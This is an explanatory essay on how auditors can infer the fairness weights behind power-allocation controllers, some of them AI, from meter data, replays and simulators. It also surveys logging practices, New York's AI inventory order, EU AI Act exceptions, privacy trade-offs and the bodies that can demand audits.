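Meters record what people received, which may differ from what the designers intended. An auditor can compare locations by megawatt-hours, hours without power or waiting times at traffic lights, preferably per resident and over a whole season.

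But as with the Texas blackouts, we can't tell why neighborhoods are treated differently from the gap alone. If Hillside gets 72 MWh and Riverside gets 32, the operator may give less weight to Riverside's residents, or it may weigh everyone equally and send less to Riverside because the wire there is longer.

Equal outcomes are just as ambiguous. Suppose an operator multiplies the square root of Riverside's energy by a weight, adds the square root of Hillside's, and maximizes the total. If both neighborhoods get 48 MWh, the weight must be 1.5, which exactly offsets the extra line capacity that each MWh to Riverside uses. If Riverside had the better connection and each MWh there used only 0.8 units of the line, equal amounts would mean that the operator counted Riverside a fifth less than Hillside.

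Neighborhood totals can also hide uneven cuts within a neighborhood. Riverside's total would be the same whether the operator rotated the cuts among its streets or always cut off the same street.

### Replaying past shortages

An auditor can separate the effects of the rule from those of the circumstances by rerunning the calculation from the records of a past shortage. The first rerun should use the published rule and the information the operator had at the time. If it doesn't reproduce the operator's actual decisions, something other than the published rule influenced them.

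On the evening of the bad forecast, this replay would give 60 and 40 MWh, matching what the operator did. A second replay with the correct demand would give 42.5 and 51.7. Together they show that the software applied the rule properly and that the forecast cost Riverside its 11.7 MWh. An auditor who ran only the second replay would wrongly conclude that the operator had broken the rule. (Even the "correct" demand is an estimate, because no meter records electricity that the operator didn't deliver.)

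Replaying the same evenings under another rule shows who would have gained. For example, with the 72 and 32 allocation, switching to Nash's rule would have given Riverside 8 MWh more each evening and Hillside 12 MWh less.

Auditing a controller that keeps a running record of who is behind takes more care, because each decision depends on earlier ones. The auditor has to replay the evenings in order, starting from the right balances. A replay can cover only the shortages that occurred, so if the line never failed during the period, the records contain no evidence about how the operator would share a much smaller supply.

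### Working backward from decisions to weights

*Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey of the field, describes methods that work backward from decisions somebody made to find the objective or constraints that would make those decisions the best choice, or close to it. Researchers have used these methods to estimate drivers' preferences from the routes they take, and the methods also have applications in power systems.

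Economists have long applied the same idea to governments. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) traces it to Christiansen, who in 1977 inverted a standard model of optimal taxation to recover the weights implied by a tax policy. According to the paper, later work that assumed a planner who maximizes consumer surplus found higher implied weights for people with high incomes. That fits the earlier example, in which allocating power by willingness to pay sent all of it to the richer neighborhood.

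Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, extended the method to programs that rank people for a benefit. They point out that a policy may put someone first because that person gains more or because the policy favors them, and you can't tell which from the ranking alone. They tested it on PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began in 1997 and paid poor households whose children went to school and saw a doctor.

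Their first step was to estimate how much each type of household gained. The government had brought 320 randomly chosen villages into the program in 1998 and made another 186 wait until 2000, so they could compare the two groups. They looked at consumption, children's sick days and missed school among 6,642 households. In the second step, they searched for the weights that best explained the program's ranking. If household A ranks above household B, then apart from errors

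weight of A × gain of A > weight of B × gain of B

One such comparison allows many possible weights, but thousands of them narrow the range considerably.

Björkegren and colleagues found that the program's ranking implied a weight about 12% lower for indigenous households, with a margin of error from roughly 4% to 19%, even though it ranked them 47% higher than otherwise similar households. Indigenous households gained much more from the payments, so with equal weights the program would have ranked them higher still. Under a revised score that the government adopted in 2003, the difference in weight was no longer statistically significant.

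They also ran the calculation forward with different values. A program designed only to improve schooling would have favored richer households and cut missed school from 0.168 to 0.140 days per child a month. One designed only to improve health would have cut sick days from 0.637 to 0.567. A council could use the same procedure to estimate the effects of its priorities before voting on them.

The method treats any outcome the analyst omits as one the policymaker doesn't value. If an auditor counts only megawatt-hours and the operator was protecting a water-treatment plant in Hillside, the result will look like favoritism toward Hillside's residents. Mistaken beliefs have a similar effect, because a bad forecast can look like a low welfare weight. Björkegren and colleagues also needed a randomized trial to measure who gained, and a utility is unlikely to cut power at random to learn how much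 each household suffers.

### How the assumed benefits change the implied weight

Björkegren and colleagues note that if an analyst wrongly assumes that benefits rise in a straight line, the estimated weights mix up how much the policymaker values each person with how quickly additional benefits lose their value. The effect is large on the line to Hillside and Riverside.

As before, an α-fair operator shifts capacity until an extra megawatt-hour in Riverside counts 1.5 times as much as one in Hillside. With a weight *w* on Riverside, this means that

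w = 1.5 × (r ÷ h)^α

The table shows the weight that an auditor would infer from 72 and 32 MWh under different assumptions.

| Assumed value of α | Implied weight on Riverside |
|---|---|
| 0 (no diminishing returns) | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 (Nash's rule) | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.30 |

From the same two meter readings, one auditor could report that the operator gives Riverside 50% extra weight and another that it counts Riverside for less than a third. (The first figure is particularly weak evidence, because a linear rule with that weight fits any division that fills the line.)

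An auditor who searches only for weights could mistake a service floor for a preference, because the operator may be following a fixed limit instead of a weight. *Inverse optimization* methods can also look for hidden limits. *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters* (2018) demonstrates this for problems with a linear objective and linear limits. The paper leaves the combination of several noisy observations to future work, and its models may imply an unreasonable objective.

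### Three rules that fit the same month

Suppose the operator publishes no formula. Every evening for a month, the line has 120 units, both neighborhoods want 80 MWh, and the meters show 72 for Hillside and 32 for Riverside. At least three rules would produce this:

- an α-fair rule with α = 0.5 that counts both neighborhoods equally
- a floor of 32 MWh, with everything else going wherever it adds the most megawatt-hours
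- Nash's rule with Riverside weighted two-thirds as much as Hillside

Residents would probably feel very differently about these rules, because the floor guarantees Riverside a minimum, while the weighted version of Nash's rule counts its people for less. But thirty identical evenings contain no more information about the rule than one, so to tell the rules apart, the auditor needs an evening when something changes.

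| Rule | 120 units (MWh) | 90 units (MWh) | 120 units, Riverside uses 2 per MWh (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, equal weights | 72 and 32 | 54 and 24 | 80 and 20 |
| Floor of 32 | 72 and 32 | 42 and 32 | 56 and 32 |
| Nash's rule, Riverside at two-thirds | 72 and 32 | 54 and 24 | 72 and 24 |

A fault that cuts the line's capacity to 90 units shows whether the controller follows the floor rule. If it does, Riverside keeps its 32 MWh and Hillside bears the whole loss. Under either of the other rules, each neighborhood loses a quarter of its supply.

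To tell weighted Nash from the α-fair rule, the auditor needs to see how the controller responds when the line capacity needed per MWh for Riverside changes. As described earlier, the second stretch of the line has half the resistance of the first. If that stretch consists of two identical cables side by side and one fails, its resistance doubles, and each MWh for Riverside uses 2 units instead of 1.5. Weighted Nash gives each neighborhood a fixed share of the line, so Hillside still gets 72 units and Riverside's 48 units now carry only 24 MWh. The α-fair rule shifts capacity away from Riverside because it has become harder to serve, giving Hillside 80 MWh and Riverside 20 MWh.

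The cable fault alone would have separated all three rules, but an auditor can't be sure that these are the only candidates. A version of Nash's rule that guarantees Hillside 24 MWh and then divides the rest of the line equally also produces 72 and 32 on a normal evening. With the cable fault, it gives 72 and 24, the same as weighted Nash. Only the cut to 90 units distinguishes the two, because the version with the guarantee then delivers 57 and 22.

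Small changes may not be enough to tell the rules apart in practice. If Riverside's use rose only from 1.5 to 1.6 units, the α-fair rule and weighted Nash would differ by 1.2 MWh in Riverside. Ordinary evening-to-evening variation in demand could easily hide that difference.

A utility may wait years for the right combination of faults, so it is more practical to run the controller in a simulator. The auditor can then make changes that would be impossible on the real network, such as giving Riverside as good a connection as Hillside, so that a difference in connections can't explain an unequal split. With 120 MWh to share, the α-fair rule would send 60 MWh to each neighborhood, while weighted Nash would send 72 to Hillside and 48 to Riverside.

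The auditor has to make sure that the simulator runs the same software as the control room, for example by feeding it recorded inputs from real evenings and checking that it makes the same decisions the control room made. A controller trained on past data could still behave differently in a shortage unlike any the auditor tried.

To establish which values a controller follows, an auditor needs records from varied conditions or permission to create such conditions in a simulator. A month of outcomes under steady conditions is not enough.

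### What the operator should record

Good logs reduce the need for detective work. For each decision, an auditor would want at least the following.

| Log entry | Example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and other inputs | Riverside expected to want 40 MWh | Separates a bad forecast from a bad rule |
| Capacity and network conditions | 120 units, with Riverside using 1.5 per MWh | Makes an accurate replay possible |
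| Formula, weights and software version | A floor of 32 MWh, in force since May 1 | Shows when the rule changed and who approved it |
| Limits that affected the decision | Riverside's floor | Distinguishes a floor from a weight |
| Manual changes | A controller in the control room spared one feeder | Separates human decisions from the software's |
| Service delivered | 72 and 32 MWh | Shows whether the network carried out the plan |

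The fourth entry would have saved the auditor much of the work above. An optimizer already calculates which limits constrain its result and by how much. On the first evening, the controller could have logged that lowering Riverside's floor by 1 MWh would free enough capacity for another 1.5 MWh in Hillside. The other two rules have no floor, so they would not produce that entry. A learned controller may not calculate anything comparable, which makes simulator access more important.

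Logs should also include the options the operator rejected, such as feeders it could have switched off but didn't.

Many utilities seem to be far from this standard. The expert Wilden quoted in October 2026 thought that most couldn't reconstruct "what an AI system read, what it did and why." An article in Utility Dive describes a similar problem in cybersecurity, where an AI tool might reduce 10,000 suspicious events a day to 500 for staff to examine, and most utilities couldn't explain why it dismissed the other 9,500. EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an opinion article, adds that most utilities run more AI than their leaders realize, because suppliers build it into other products.

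These are judgments by people who know the industry, and none comes with survey data. The cybersecurity example is also about alerts rather than decisions about who gets power. But the same problem would arise with power decisions, because an auditor can't replay a decision if nobody saved its inputs.

EEPower's article recommends that utilities log each model retraining as carefully as they log changes to the relays that protect their equipment. It would also require every action that changes the grid's state to be traceable to a human decision or a human-approved procedure. Such a record would make someone accountable for each power cut, but it wouldn't reveal the values behind the rule unless the approved procedure contained the formula and its weights.

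### New York's order and the European AI Act

Regulators have started by asking where utilities use AI. In March 2026, Arizona utility regulator Lea Márquez Peterson opened an inquiry into using AI to deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably (Arizona Corporation Commission, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry*, 2026).

New York went further on September 17, when its Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file, within 60 days, an inventory of every use of AI in their operations. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that they must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted standards for AI governance. The order covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives." Taken literally, that could include conventional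 dispatch software.

The utilities will have to report twice a year and state whether each model is generative AI or an older type of machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Neither news account mentions utilities being asked which neighborhoods gain or lose. The commission may ask later, since it listed algorithmic bias among its concerns. With an inventory, it would at least know which systems to ask about.

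According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A program that decides which district to serve first might therefore fall outside this category if it isn't a safety component.

The act exempts the critical infrastructure systems that do fall within it from the two provisions that come closest to requiring an account of who gains and who loses. The first requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, including which groups it is likely to affect and what specific harms they might suffer. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* shows an explicit exception for critical infrastructure. The second gives people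 a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly harms them, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows the same exception. Even without these exceptions, neither provision would specifically require a comparison by location.

An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the other duties for high-risk infrastructure systems to December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

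### Privacy and security

A complete public log would reveal private information about the residents it is meant to protect. Frequent meter readings can show when a family is away, and a list of protected homes could reveal who depends on medical equipment. Publishing only neighborhood totals avoids this but hides whether one street always loses power first. A reasonable compromise is to give household records to an auditor bound by confidentiality and publish the totals, merging any group small enough to identify a single home into a larger one.

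Details about the network, especially the exact limits of lines and which circuits serve hospitals, can also help an attacker. EEPower's article argues that regulators need to know what a system does, what authority it has, how it has performed and what its audit trail contains, but not how its makers built it. Utilities could file sensitive details confidentially for reviewers with clearance, as they already do under North American grid-security standards.

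That would protect suppliers' trade secrets, but a record of past performance may not show which rule the controller follows, as the month of identical evenings showed. Regulators would also need to run the controller under conditions they choose. They can do this without seeing its code or training data, so suppliers could still keep those secret. An attacker would probably gain little from learning that Riverside counts two-thirds as much as Hillside, so utilities have a much weaker security argument for hiding the weights than for hiding a map of critical circuits.

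### Who can demand an audit

A utility regulator is usually in the best position to check this, because it can demand records and order changes. New York's Public Service Law (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *General powers of commission in respect to gas and electricity*) lets the state commission, after an investigation and a hearing, order a gas company to obtain more gas if customers need it for adequate service. Some city councils have similar authority. In 2021, the New Orleans council ordered an investigation into its utility's excessive power cuts.

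Traffic signals generally belong to a city or state, so a utility regulator's inquiry won't cover them. An independent government auditor may be able to examine them, but might have less power to enforce its findings. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes the New York state comptroller's follow-up to a 2023 audit of New York City agencies. The city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations. It still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own.

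The comptroller also found no formal process for the public to raise concerns about these systems. The city council has required a new office to assess the tools and handle complaints. That office was due by June 2026, but City Hall had announced little beyond funding for six positions.

For now, a Riverside resident who suspects an unfair weight would probably have to persuade a regulator, a council or an auditor to investigate. Whether that body could test the software might depend on the supplier, since most utilities license their AI models instead of building them, according to EEPower's article. A regulator could require utilities to include access for auditors in their licensing contracts. That access would be much harder to negotiate after a blackout, when the supplier has a reason to refuse.
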